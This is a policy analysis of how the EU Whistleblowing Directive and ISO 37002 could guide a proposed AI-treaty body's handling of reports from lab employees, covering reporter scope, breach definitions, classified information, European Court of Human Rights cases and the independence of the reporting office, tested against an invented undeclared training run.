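# The EU Whistleblowing Directive and ISO 37002 as design standards for a treaty body that receives reports from AI lab employees

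## The two standards and the treaty body they would serve

Whistleblowers report wrongdoing that they know about from the inside, usually through their work. Many countries have laws that protect them, and many companies run hotlines for them. Some proposals for an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence now include whistleblowing too. An employee who knows that their AI lab is breaking the agreement would tell the international organization that checks compliance, called the treaty body here. This body has only been proposed, and the proposals give little detail on how it would receive a report, who would read it, or what the employee would hear back.

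Two existing texts go into such detail. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblowing Directive, sets rules for how the authorities of EU member states receive and handle reports. ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), better known as ISO 37002, gives organizations of any kind guidance on the same work. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. Neither text was written for a treaty body. Some of their provisions would still work for one, some would need rewriting, and some would have no effect unless states took on new obligations.

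### The directive

The Whistleblowing Directive is an EU law addressed to the member states (Article 29), so a company in Munich must follow the German act that puts it into effect (the transposition), not the directive itself. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the directive on 23 October 2019. States had until 17 December 2021 to pass their national acts, and until 17 December 2023 for the rule on internal channels in companies with 50 to 249 workers. Many missed the first deadline. Six later EU acts have amended the directive.

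The directive sets what Article 1 calls "common minimum standards". Article 25 lets a state give the reporting person (the directive's term for the whistleblower) more than the minimum, but forbids it to use the directive as a reason to give less than it did before. The rules that apply to a reporting person are therefore national, and they differ between states. Because the directive had to work in more than two dozen legal systems, it mostly specifies results and leaves states to decide how to achieve them, which is convenient for someone designing a treaty body.

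A report can take three routes. Internal reporting stays within the company or public body. External reporting goes to a "competent authority" that the state designates. Public disclosure makes the information public. States must ensure that companies with 50 or more workers have an internal channel. They must also encourage people to try it first where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation, but under Article 10 a person may go straight to the authority.

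The EU directive protects a person who goes public in only two situations. In the first, the person has already reported to the authority, and no appropriate action followed in time. In the second, the person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an external report would bring retaliation or achieve little. Article 15 gives collusion between the authority and the perpetrator as one example of why a report might achieve little. This example is the closest the directive comes to the situation a treaty body would face, where the government may be behind the breach. In that case the directive protects going public, but it provides no second authority beyond the reach of the first, which is the role a treaty body would fill.

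Under the directive, an international organization cannot be a competent authority, because Article 5(14) defines one as "any national authority designated to receive reports", together with those designated for the directive's other duties. Article 6(4) makes a partial exception by protecting people who report to the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies on the same conditions as people who report to a national authority. The EU AI Office's channel for reports about AI developers falls under this exception. The scheme can therefore include a recipient above the level of the state, because one body of law binds the recipient, the state and the employer. If an employee in Lyon reports to an EU agency and loses her job for it, a French court can apply the French law that implements the directive. An organization that receives a report from an employee in a country outside any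 such union has no court to turn to unless a treaty provides one.

### ISO 37002

ISO's technical committee on the governance of organizations, TC 309, prepared ISO 37002, and ISO published the first edition in July 2021. The standard is a guideline that organizations are not legally required to follow, although ISO suggests that it can help them comply with whatever whistleblowing law applies.

ISO 37002 is based on the principles of trust, impartiality and protection. ISO links trust to visible commitment from leadership, early reporting and less harmful treatment of those who report. Its subclauses reflect the other two principles, with one on protecting and supporting the whistleblower and another on protecting the subjects of a report. The standard sets out four steps for handling reports: receiving them, assessing them, addressing them and concluding the case. Assessment covers both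 the alleged wrongdoing and the risk that somebody will harm the person who reported it. Other clauses cover leadership, planning, resources, evaluation and improvement, following the common structure of ISO's management-system standards.

ISO publishes the contents list, introduction and definitions of ISO 37002 for free but sells the operative clauses, so this account of the standard is based on the free parts and on reliable commentary.

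ISO 37002's definitions would fit a treaty body better than the directive's. An "organization" can be an authority or an institution, public or private, and "wrongdoing" includes breaches of international law, so a violation of an AI treaty would count. The difficulty is that the standard assumes the report goes to the organization where the wrongdoing happened. Its introduction refers to "internal whistleblowing policies" and to wrongdoing that "comes to the attention of the affected organization" through people within or close to it. The benefits it lists, such as catching trouble early, recovering lost assets and keeping good staff, all go to that organization. Managers there can immediately open the files, suspend someone or halt a project.

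A treaty body could do none of this inside a lab in another country. ISO 37002's examples of whistleblowers include contractors, suppliers, clients and investors as well as staff, but nearly all of them have some business relationship with the organization. A lab's employees would have no such relationship with the treaty body. The treaty body could, and probably should, adopt ISO 37002 as it stands for complaints about its own inspectors, but receiving reports of other people's violations is a different job.

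Both texts assume that whoever receives a report has power over the place where the breach occurred. A competent authority has that power by law, and an organization has it because it manages the place. A treaty body verifies that states comply with the treaty, and the violator may be the home state (the state with jurisdiction over the lab and its employee).

### The treaty body on paper

Neither the treaty nor the body that would receive reports from AI lab employees exists today. In June 2026 Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, asked what inspectorate a future multilateral AI treaty would need, and expressly left aside whether such a treaty is politically achievable. They used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from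 an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties. From this they argue for a new organization with its own staff, which would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud use and send inspectors where something looked wrong. They list anomalies, requests from states and routine visits as triggers for inspections, but not reports from employees.

Two draft treaties provide for a body that could receive reports from AI lab employees. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would require states to protect people who report dangerous AI development to the state or to "a trusted international entity", but it does not specify what that entity is or how it would work. The fuller provision is Article X, *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*, of a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone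 Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The draft calls its treaty body the ISIA.

Article X would require the ISIA to maintain "secure, confidential, and, optionally anonymous reporting channels", and would require states to set up domestic channels that connect with them. It covers anyone with material information who makes a credible, good-faith report to the ISIA or a member state about actual, attempted or planned violations. This includes employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials. Protection extends to family members and close associates who help or are at risk. States would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting and imprisonment. They would also have to offer asylum and arrange safe travel. Non-disclosure agreements could not block a report. Mistreating a whistleblower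 or leaking a protected identity would itself violate the treaty.

A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. A majority of the ISIA's Executive Council would have to approve it, and the state where the site is located would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in. That state would also have a say in choosing the inspectors.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a parallel version, with a long commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt superintelligence development, and they concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The commentary explains the origins of the whistleblower clauses. The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency,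 which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, encourage internal reporting and provide channels for it. But neither the safeguards nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty would protect an informant from a government determined to retaliate. The asylum clause has a stronger precedent in a 1949 United States law that allowed the country to admit up to a hundred defectors a year, with their immediate families.

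Two features of this version would worry a lab employee. Challenge inspections need consensus on the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The treaty body must also pass everything it receives, including employees' reports, to those two governments unfiltered. Under the same article, it may disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. Scher and colleagues do not reconcile these two requirements, and on a literal reading an American or Chinese employee's report would go to the employee's own government.

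Both versions of Article X omit the daily work of handling reports. They set no time limit for acknowledging a report and no duty to tell the person who made it about the outcome. They also have no rule on which staff may read the report and no method for deciding whether the information is credible, although an inspection depends on that decision. The directive and ISO 37002 can help fill these gaps.

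Researchers on verification disagree about how much anyone would use the channel. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count whistleblower programs as one of six largely independent ways to check compliance, along with such things as security features in chips and national intelligence. They consider the programs simple, well precedented and ready to implement, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those people are. The number of people who work on large AI models is encouraging. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. A hidden data center would add builders, chip suppliers and finance staff. But a state could confine the work to a few people it has vetted and monitors, and automating AI engineering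 could shrink the number further.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is more pessimistic. It sketches a strong version of the idea, in which a designated group of people who are certain to have relevant knowledge travel regularly, each alone, to a secure neutral facility where they can speak without fear. To protect state secrets, each visitor might pass on as little as a single bit of information, which the facility would pool with the others before anyone saw the result. The report then explains that a state could defeat this scheme by keeping the forbidden work away from everyone in the group, staffing it with loyalists, or threatening people's families in private. The state could also let it be known that everyone in the group will suffer if anyone talks, in which case even perfect anonymity would not help.

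After a brief discussion, Harack and colleagues adopt the working assumption that whistleblower systems can be useful in relatively open domains, such as academic research in open societies, but not in closed ones, such as militaries or secret government projects. Neither they nor Baker and colleagues could draw on a trial of such a program under an AI treaty. This pessimism seems right for a military project with handpicked staff, but less obviously right for a commercial lab, which hired its engineers for their skill and whose rivals would readily hire them.

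### A test case and a way of sorting

The following case is invented. It gives every provision the same test.

A treaty requires its members to declare large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. A lab in State A, which is a party to the treaty, is partway through an undeclared run that ends in ten weeks. Six employees know about the run, and one of them reports it to the treaty body, which has its seat in State B.

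The treaty in this case is milder than the one Scher and colleagues drafted, which would ban training above 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and that limit. A duty to declare is less demanding for states, and verification schemes commonly start from declarations anyway. The ten weeks matter because the model will exist once they are over, and an inspection could then establish only that someone made it. Only six people know of the run, so almost any detail in the report helps the lab guess who wrote it. The border matters because State B's law does not apply to the lab, and State A's law may favor the lab. The case leaves open whether State A's government knows of the run, because the employee may not know.

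Each provision of the directive or of ISO 37002 then falls into one of three classes. The classification comes from neither text.

Some provisions carry over as written because they depend only on the recipient's own conduct. For example, Article 12(5) of the directive requires special training for the staff who handle reports, and a treaty body can train its staff even if State A objects.

Other provisions keep their purpose but need new wording, because they rely on law that the recipient of a report and the reporting person share inside the EU. Article 17, for example, subjects the handling of personal data to the EU's data protection regulation. A treaty body would have to write its own rules for the same purpose and bind its staff to them.

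The rest need a legal duty on states, because the treaty body cannot achieve the result alone. Article 19 requires member states to prohibit retaliation. If the lab dismisses the employee, the treaty body can protest, but only a court or an authority in State A can reinstate her. The treaty would have to oblige State A to provide for reinstatement, and State A would have to comply.

This classification shows only whether a provision could operate at all, not how much it would achieve against a determined state. Even a body with superbly trained staff will receive no reports if all six employees are loyal. Provisions that need a duty on states are also weak if State A's government is running the project in secret, because a government that has already broken one promise under the treaty is unlikely to keep another for the benefit of the person who exposed it. The same duty could work quite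 well if the lab has deceived its own government, since State A would have its own reasons to want the report.

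## Who may report, what counts as a breach, and the exclusion of classified information

A treaty body must decide whose reports it will protect and what those reports may be about. The opening articles of the European Union's directive define both broadly, but they leave state secrets to the member states. This is a serious gap for a treaty body, because the suspect may be a state.

### Who may report

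Article 4 covers people in the private or public sector who learned of a breach through their work. They include employees, civil servants, self-employed people, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. Former staff qualify, as do job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment. Under recital 37, one of the numbered explanations that precede the directive's articles, nationality makes no difference, which matters at labs that hire from abroad. Protection also extends to people who help with a report in confidence, and to colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation at work.

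Covering contractors helps in the test case, because the best witness may not be an engineer. Suppose a technician at a rented data center counts 10,000 chips working on the lab's job, each able to perform about 10^15 operations a second but reaching 40% of that speed in practice. Over ten weeks, or about six million seconds, they would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is 24 times the 10^24 ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. An engineer who writes one part of the training code may not know how many chips the lab is using. The technician does, though he may not know whether they are training a new model or serving customers on an old one. Article 5(2) lets him report, since it includes breaches in organizations he has contact with through his work.

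*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends covering outside firms that assess a model's risks and people whom an employer wrongly takes for whistleblowers. The directive would probably cover the outside assessors as self-employed people, volunteers or a supplier's staff. It has no express rule for people who are wrongly suspected, although its clause on colleagues might protect some of them. ISO 37002 names "perceived whistleblowers" among the people whom detrimental conduct can harm. In the test case, the lab has six suspects, one of whom wrote the report. A treaty should cover all six, because a manager who guesses at random will punish the wrong person five times out of six.

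Recital 36 explains why the directive is limited to the workplace. People who depend on an employer for income are economically vulnerable to it, whereas ordinary complainants and bystanders need no protection against retaliation. This reasoning holds as long as the employer is the one retaliating. But if State A is behind the run, it can arrest a neighbor who photographed the cooling equipment as easily as an engineer. The treaty body should therefore accept information from anyone, and the treaty should protect anyone whom the home state could punish for giving it. The directive's protection of relatives is too narrow for the same reason, since it covers only work-related harm. Article X of the draft treaty, which covers family members at risk, is a better model. Opening the channel this widely will bring in more reports from people who know very little.

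### What counts as a breach

Article 5(1) defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful and relates to the EU laws and policy areas that the directive lists, such as product safety and nuclear safety. An act or omission that defeats the object or purpose of those rules is also a breach, even if it is formally lawful. Article 5(2) defines "information on breaches", the material that a person may report. It covers reasonable suspicions as well as knowledge, breaches that are very likely to happen as well as past ones, and attempts to conceal breaches.

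Much of this would suit a treaty body. An employee could report the run before it started, once the lab had booked the chips and fixed a date, which would give inspectors more than ten weeks. She could also report that managers had disguised the cluster as a customer service, even if she had never seen the training code. Under Recital 19, the directive's list also covers each law's later amendments and implementing measures. A treaty drafted the same way would keep the channel's scope correct whenever the parties revised the compute threshold.

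The clause on object and purpose covers what recital 42 calls abusive practices, which comply with the letter of a law but defeat its aim. The directive applies the clause to corporate tax arrangements, for example. An AI lab could similarly try to avoid a treaty's requirement to declare training above 10^24 operations by stopping at 6 × 10^23, saving the model, and starting a "new" run of the same size from the saved copy. Neither run would cross the threshold, but the finished model would have taken 1.2 × 10^24 operations to train. If the treaty counted each run separately and had no such clause, an employee who reported this would be reporting lawful conduct.

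The clause sacrifices some clarity, because a lab and its employee may honestly disagree about what a threshold is for. That is tolerable at the reporting stage, where the clause determines only whether the treaty body will look at the report and whether the employee keeps her protection. Whether State A has violated the treaty is a separate decision.

If the treaty body copied the directive's definition literally, it would miss the violation it most needs to hear about, a breach by the state. In the test case, State A has the duty to declare the run. If the lab told a ministry about the run and the ministry kept quiet, the lab may have done nothing unlawful. The breach took place in the ministry, and Article 5(2) covers only breaches in organizations where the reporting person works or has worked, or with which they have had contact through work. Most engineers would have had no contact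 with the ministry. Also, if State A never passed a law to implement the treaty, the lab breaks no national rule even if it tells nobody about the run.

ISO's definition avoids this problem because it treats wrongdoing as any past, present or future action or omission that can cause harm, so it applies whether the lab or the ministry was at fault. But the notes to the definition also include bullying, conflicts of interest, gross waste and breaches of a company's code of conduct. A company can deal with all of these, but a treaty body that adopted the whole definition would invite complaints from every lab in every member state about matters it had no power to address. States could fairly object that they had agreed to declare training runs, not to accept international supervision of their workplaces. The directive limits such complaints by tying breaches to listed laws, and its recital 22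 lets states send purely personal grievances to other procedures.

Ganz and Koch make a stronger argument for a wide definition. They point out that whistleblower laws that cover only legal violations leave people unprotected where no law yet covers the danger, which is common in AI. They would protect reports of "dangers to public health and safety" in general. Their fallback is a threshold like the one in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage. This is good advice for a national legislature, but a treaty body with a mandate to verify declarations could do little about a dangerous model that its developer had properly declared. An employee who reported such a model to the body would take a serious risk for little result. Unless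 the treaty itself regulates such dangers, reports of them belong with national authorities.

The better choice is to keep the directive's definition and remove its link to a particular organization. A breach would then be any act or omission, by a state party or by anyone under its jurisdiction, that is contrary to the treaty's requirements or defeats their object or purpose. The wording on suspicions, likely breaches and concealment could stay as it is. This definition is harder to apply than ISO's because the reporting person has to know roughly what the treaty requires, not just that something harmful is going on.

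### What the reporting person has to believe

Article 6(1) of the directive protects a person who had reasonable grounds, at the time of reporting, to believe that the information was true and fell within the directive's scope. Recital 32 confirms that a person who makes an honest mistake keeps this protection. Suppose the treaty's threshold is 10^24 operations, and an employee reports an undeclared run that turns out to need only 8 × 10^23. The run was undeclared, as she reported, but it did not breach the treaty. The treaty body closes the case, and she stays protected if her error was reasonable.

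Whether a belief is reasonable depends on who is reporting. The ISO test is whether a person in the same circumstances would hold the same belief, and Ganz and Koch would also require that person to have similar expertise. An engineer who plans training runs should be able to roughly estimate the compute, while a technician could rely on the number of chips. The treaty body could make this easier by restating the threshold in terms that staff can observe, such as a certain number of chips of a given type used for a certain number of weeks.

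Under Recital 43, a person needs no positive evidence to be protected, but the directive does not cover unsubstantiated rumor, hearsay, or information that is already fully public. A seventh employee who had only heard talk of the run in the canteen would not meet this standard. The treaty body could still read her message and compare it with data on power use, but it should warn her that she might have no claim to protection if the lab found out.

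Motive is irrelevant under recital 32. The draft treaty's Article X instead tests whether a report is made in good faith. In 2015 the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression warned that people could misread "good faith" as a question about motive rather than about the truth of the information. The European Court of Human Rights quoted the warning in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). The same judgment reproduces a 2010 resolution of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which denies good faith to anyone pursuing "unlawful or unethical objectives". An engineer who has accepted a job at a rival lab may have accurate information about the run, but her old employer's lawyers would dwell on the new job. A treaty should use the directive's test, which keeps attention on the run and still excludes anyone who knowingly reports something false.

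### Classified information and trade secrets

None of these definitions helps an employee whose government has classified her work. Article 3(2) preserves each member state's responsibility for national security and its power to protect its essential security interests, and Article 3(3)(a) preserves laws on the protection of classified information. Both rules limit Article 21(2), which frees a reporting person from liability for breaking confidentiality. The directive contains no test of whether a classification was justified.

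State A could easily use a similar exclusion. Suppose it classifies the lab's project in the third week, on the ground that the model has military uses. The run and the six employees have not changed, but from that day a report to the treaty body may be a crime, and a law modeled on the directive would give the employee who made it no defense. The draft treaty's rule that non-disclosure agreements cannot block a report would not solve this by itself, because a classification order is not an agreement.

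The directive takes the opposite approach to trade secrets. The design of a model and the layout of a computing cluster are commercially valuable, and a lab could normally sue an employee who passed them on. Article 21(7) makes it lawful to report them if the person meets the directive's conditions, which include having reasonable grounds to believe that the report was necessary to reveal a breach. Article 16(4) requires states to ensure that authorities do not use or disclose the secrets beyond what is necessary for proper follow-up. A treaty body could bind itself to that restriction, but making the report lawful would require a change in State A's law.

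This arrangement would also be a sensible starting point for classified information. The directive probably excludes such information more because the EU's powers are limited than because of any judgment about the value of the reports. Recital 24 describes national security as the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU had little power to allow reports containing classified material. States negotiating an AI treaty don't have this limit, since they can agree to reveal military facts to each other.

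### The argument over a treaty override

A treaty could provide that national secrecy law does not apply to reports to the treaty body. The best argument for this override is that State A has already promised, in the treaty, to declare large training runs. It may have an interest in hiding this run from the public or its rivals, but it cannot reasonably claim a right to hide it from the treaty body. Without an override, any government that decided to violate the treaty could also block reports the same day by classifying the information.

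Governments would have serious objections. Besides revealing that a run exists, a report might include the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which others could use to run it), the location of other facilities, or details of military uses that the treaty permits. The treaty body's staff would come from many countries, some of them rivals of State A, and State A could not take back a secret once they had read it. An unlimited override would let thousands of employees decide individually what to send abroad, and foreign intelligence services would have good reason to encourage them. Even the EU's members, which are close partners with a common court, did not let the directive override their secrecy laws, so powers that distrust each other are very unlikely to let a treaty do so.

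The override protects the fact that a run exists, while the objections mostly concern everything else that a report might carry.

### What the Strasbourg cases add

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against the states of the Council of Europe, has had to weigh secrecy against disclosure in individual cases. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guja v. Moldova* (2008) arose from official papers that reached a newspaper, among them an interior ministry letter that bore no confidentiality marking. The court held that public employees who expose wrongdoing at work should have protection in certain circumstances. Yurttaguel (2024) lists the six criteria that it set for deciding when:

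- the reporting channel used
- the public interest in the information
- its authenticity
- the employee's good faith
- the damage to the employer
- the severity of the sanction

*Bucur and Toma v. Romania* applied this approach to state secrets. Constantin Bucur worked in a telephone-monitoring department of the Romanian Intelligence Service. At a press conference in 1996, he played recordings of intercepted calls and alleged that the service was illegally tapping journalists, politicians and others. A Romanian court convicted him of disclosing top secret information (Nowicki, *Bucur i Toma przeciwko Rumunii*, 2013), and the European Implementation Network's *Government surveillance in Romania* gives his sentence as two years' imprisonment. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favor (*Affaire Bucur et Toma c. Roumanie*, 2013), so a top secret marking does not by itself decide a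 case before that court.

Another part of the ruling is closer to a treaty body's situation. Romania had refused to give the court some of the documents it needed, on the ground that they were state secrets. According to APADOR-CH's *România plătește la CEDO telefoanele ascultate în țară*, the court made the very rare finding that this refusal breached Romania's duty to cooperate with it. APADOR-CH is a Romanian human rights group that supported the applicants, so it had reason to welcome the ruling. The finding is still a useful precedent, because Romania had accepted the court's authority by treaty and its own secrecy law did not excuse it from supplying evidence.

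*Halet* concerned a private company and professional secrecy. Luxembourg's courts had convicted an employee who disclosed 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favor by twelve votes to five, according to its press release, reprinted by the Finnish bar association (Asianajajaliitto, *EIT:n suuri jaosto*, 2023). The judges rejected a requirement that the information be new, because further facts can still contribute to an ongoing debate (Oxford Law Blogs, 2023). That rule suits a treaty body better than the directive's exclusion of public information, since an insider could confirm what satellite images had only suggested.

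These cases would give the employee in State A limited comfort. All three depended on how judges weighed the public interest against the harm years after the disclosure, and judges can disagree. As eucrim's *ECtHR* reports, a smaller panel of the same court had ruled against Halet in May 2021, finding the public interest too weak to outweigh the harm to the company. Bucur waited more than sixteen years for his judgment, and in November 2021 the Romanian government's *Information Note on the question of general measures* (2021) was still reporting on the reforms the case required. The employee has ten weeks, and she may live outside the court's jurisdiction, which does not cover the United States or China. But a confidential report to a treaty body should do less damage than a press conference, so the balance ought to favor her more than it favored Bucur.

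### A narrower override

A more predictable solution would specify in advance which secrets a person may report. The *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (Open Society Justice Initiative, 2013), known as the Tshwane Principles, partly do this. Twenty-two organizations and academic centers drafted them after consulting more than 500 experts from over 70 countries. They do not bind states, although the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2013) welcomed them.

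Principle 37 protects disclosures of listed kinds of wrongdoing by public personnel, whatever the classification of the information. Public personnel include a government's contractors, so an engineer would be covered if her lab was working for State A. The list includes criminal offenses and dangers to public health and safety, but not treaty violations as such. An undeclared run would qualify only if State A had made it a crime or if the model was dangerous enough. An AI treaty would have to add its own violations to the list.

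Other parts of the Principles would make classification harder to abuse. A company cannot invoke national security unless a responsible public authority confirms the claim, and a minister's certificate is not conclusive. A security interest is not legitimate if its real purpose is to conceal a violation of the law. Principle 10 also suits AI well. Under it, a state should not keep secret that it has or is acquiring weapons of mass destruction, but it may withhold details of how it makes them and what they can do.

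The same distinction would produce a limited override. The employee could tell the treaty body whatever State A should have declared: that the run exists, where it is, how large it is and when it will end. Secrecy law would continue to protect the weights, the code and any military application. State A would lose control only of facts it had already agreed to disclose, and the employee would know in advance what she could report. However, a short statement without documents is harder to check, and the treaty body might need an inspection to confirm it.

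The alternatives are less suitable on their own. Principle 43 offers a public interest defense for disclosures outside the protected categories, but State A's courts would apply it only after the disclosure, and according to the introduction to the Principles, courts in many countries defer heavily to governments on national security. Under Principle 39, states should "establish or identify" independent bodies to receive classified disclosures. Such a body could tell the treaty body only that a violation had occurred. This would work well if the lab had deceived the government, but an employee who suspected the government itself might not trust a national body.

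Some reports will contain more than they should, so security vetting of the treaty body's staff would make the limited override easier to accept. Principle 35 recommends that, where possible, an overseer's staff be vetted by an institution that the overseer does not oversee, so State A should have no veto over who reads reports about State A. The treaty body would also need a rule like Article 16(4) for any excess material. Scher and colleagues' requirement to pass all information unfiltered to the United States and China would have to be dropped, because other governments are unlikely to relax their secrecy laws on those terms.

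Even a limited override needs a duty on states not to prosecute the employee, and a government that is hiding the training run may prosecute her anyway. Her best hope would then be an independent court in State A, or asylum abroad. But the prosecution would violate the treaty and, unlike the training run, would be difficult to hide from the other parties.

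## Independence of the channel and the staff who run it

The employee in State A has to trust officials she has never met, and her own government may help choose and pay them. An AI treaty would achieve little without the states that host the labs, and those states will want a say in running the organization they finance. Suppose State A holds a seat on the treaty body's governing council.

The European Union's directive requires authorities to set up "independent and autonomous" channels for external reports (Article 11(2)(a)). Its definition of that phrase is much narrower than the wording, which suggests protection against government pressure on the authority.

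### What makes a channel independent

Under Article 12(1), a channel is independent and autonomous if it meets two criteria. The authority must design and run the channel to keep information complete, intact and confidential, and to prevent its own unauthorized staff from accessing that information. The channel must also allow durable storage of information so that the authority can investigate further.

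Both criteria concern only the handling of information. A channel would still meet them if a minister could appoint the head of the authority, dismiss her at will and set her budget every year. Article 11(1) requires states to give their authorities "adequate resources", but it doesn't define "adequate" or stop a government from cutting the funding after an awkward investigation.

The recitals add little to Article 12(1). Recital 64 lists courts, regulators, police forces, anti-corruption bodies and ombudsmen as possible authorities, although a police force usually answers to a minister and an ombudsman usually doesn't. Recital 65 calls for safeguards where a state runs a central channel, for instance for reports about state aid (public subsidies to companies), but these are meant to secure the directive's own "requirements of independence and autonomy", which are the ones already in Article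 12(1). Recital 73 is more practical, suggesting that the channel may have to be separate from the authority's ordinary complaints system and its internal communications.

The directive has stricter impartiality rules for companies than for national authorities. Article 9(1)(c) requires a company to designate an "impartial person or department" to follow up internal reports, and under recital 56 that person should have no conflicts of interest. The articles on external channels contain no such requirement, probably because a compliance officer works for the firm under suspicion, while a national authority normally has no stake in whether a food company broke hygiene rules. A treaty body whose council includes a state with a stake in the outcome is in the compliance officer's position, so its drafters should start from Article 9 on this point.

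Article 12(1) is still worth copying for its restrictions on who can open a file. If each person with access has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 5% with five people and about 39% with fifty. The treaty body can restrict access without anyone's help, so it can adopt the article as written.

### Independence of the institution

In other fields, EU legislators have demanded much more. EUDAIMONIA (2024), a research project at the University of Liège, lists what EU law requires of national competition authorities, mainly under Directive 2019/1. The authority must be independent, have sufficient resources and be able to spend its budget independently. States must appoint the members of its decision-making body through clear, transparent procedures that national law sets in advance, and may not dismiss them for doing their job correctly.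 Aviation law is less demanding. According to a parallel table by EUDAIMONIA (2026), an aviation authority may take any legal form and needs independence only when it makes technical decisions, though it must have the resources and staff for its work.

The Whistleblowing Directive requires less institutional independence than either of these laws, but the difference matters less inside the EU because the Directive can rely on guarantees in other laws. For example, Recital 65 directs reports about cartels to the competition authorities, which are independent under competition law. A treaty body has no other law to rely on, so its only guarantees of independence will be those written into the treaty.

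Financial regulation adds outside monitoring. Since a 2019 reform, the European Securities and Markets Authority and its sister agencies have had to promote and monitor the independence of national supervisors. According to *Independence of Securities Regulators* (2025), their criteria cover how well the governing body functions, how the supervisor manages conflicts of interest, and how transparent it is. The treaty body would need a similar outside monitor, because its council could hardly judge whether it was itself interfering too much.

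ISO 37002 addresses independence through its principle of impartiality. It distinguishes three roles. The governing body has "ultimate accountability" for the whole organization, top management directs and controls it, and the whistleblowing management function has the responsibility and authority to operate the reporting system. Clause 5.1 covers leadership by the governing body and top management, while clause 5.3 separately covers the function and delegated decision-making. Safecall, which sells whistleblowing services, adds in *ISO 37002 Whistleblowing Standards* that at least one channel should lead to an authority outside the normal management hierarchy. This is Safecall's paraphrase, and the company profits if others follow it, but the advice is sensible.

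In ISO 37002's terms, the treaty body's council would be the governing body, the director general and her deputies would be top management, and a small reports office would be the whistleblowing management function. Separating the office from top management would help if the director general wanted good relations with State A and preferred not to hear about the run. It would not protect the office from the council, because ISO 37002 places nobody above the governing body. A company's board usually has reasons to want to know about fraud, whereas the council's members include the states that might violate the treaty.

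Impartiality also differs from independence. An impartial official weighs the employee's report and State A's denial by the same standard, but only independence protects her from losing her post for doing so.

### When the suspect sits on the council

State A could put pressure on the reports office mainly through the office's budget, appointments, officials on loan from State A's government, and requests to see the file. The directive's definition of an independent channel helps with loaned officials and file requests, but does not address the budget or appointments.

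Suppose the treaty body spends $100 million a year, the reports office receives 2% of that budget, and State A contributes a fifth of it. If State A stopped paying and the body cut all its spending by the same proportion, the office would lose $400,000 of its $2 million. Fixing the office's share in the treaty would prevent the council from cutting its budget by more than that, and a reserve of $400,000 would cover the loss for a year.

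Control over single payments is more dangerous in the test case, because the run ends in ten weeks, possibly before the next annual budget. If a finance committee with a delegate from State A has to approve travel, the delegate will learn from a request to send two interviewers to the lab's city that somebody there has talked. Like the competition authorities, the office should spend its budget independently, without prior approval, and auditors should check the accounts afterwards.

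Appointments influence the office more slowly, but they affect every case. A head of office who hopes for a second term needs votes, possibly including State A's. The treaty should borrow the competition rules on transparent appointment and protection from dismissal, and add a single non-renewable term.

Deciding who could remove a bad head is harder. The council should never have that power, because State A could then vote on a dismissal while a report about State A is open, and barring it from the vote would reveal that the report exists. A panel of judges could hold the power instead, on grounds that the treaty lists.

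Seconded officials are a problem because the treaty body would probably need them. They work for an international organization while still employed by their own governments, to which they expect to return. Few people understand large training runs, and many of them live in the states with the largest labs, so the treaty body might well accept engineers from State A. Article 12(1) keeps out unauthorized staff but places no limit on whom the authority may authorize, so the channel would still meet the definition if a manager gave State A's engineer a password.

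The treaty body should close this gap by keeping seconded staff out of the reports office. A ban on all citizens of State A would be simpler to enforce but less accurate. An engineer who emigrated years ago and works directly for the treaty body may have no ties to her old government, while an official seconded from one of State A's allies may be under orders to help it. The test should be whether a government has power over someone's salary, career or family. Staff with such ties should have to declare them and stay out of the cases they affect.

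This rule limits the office's access to expertise. To assess a report, the office may need to know whether 10,000 chips could exceed the treaty's threshold in ten weeks, and the best person to ask may be State A's engineer down the hall. The office could ask him hypothetically, but an exact number of chips might point to a particular data center. Asking about several clusters of different sizes at once would be safer.

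Of the pressures on the channel, Article 12(1) comes closest to addressing a council member's request to see the file. It requires the channel to keep information confidential, which should be reason enough to refuse. However, its rule on access mentions only staff, and State A's delegate might argue that it does not bind members of the governing body. The treaty should state explicitly that no delegate may see a report.

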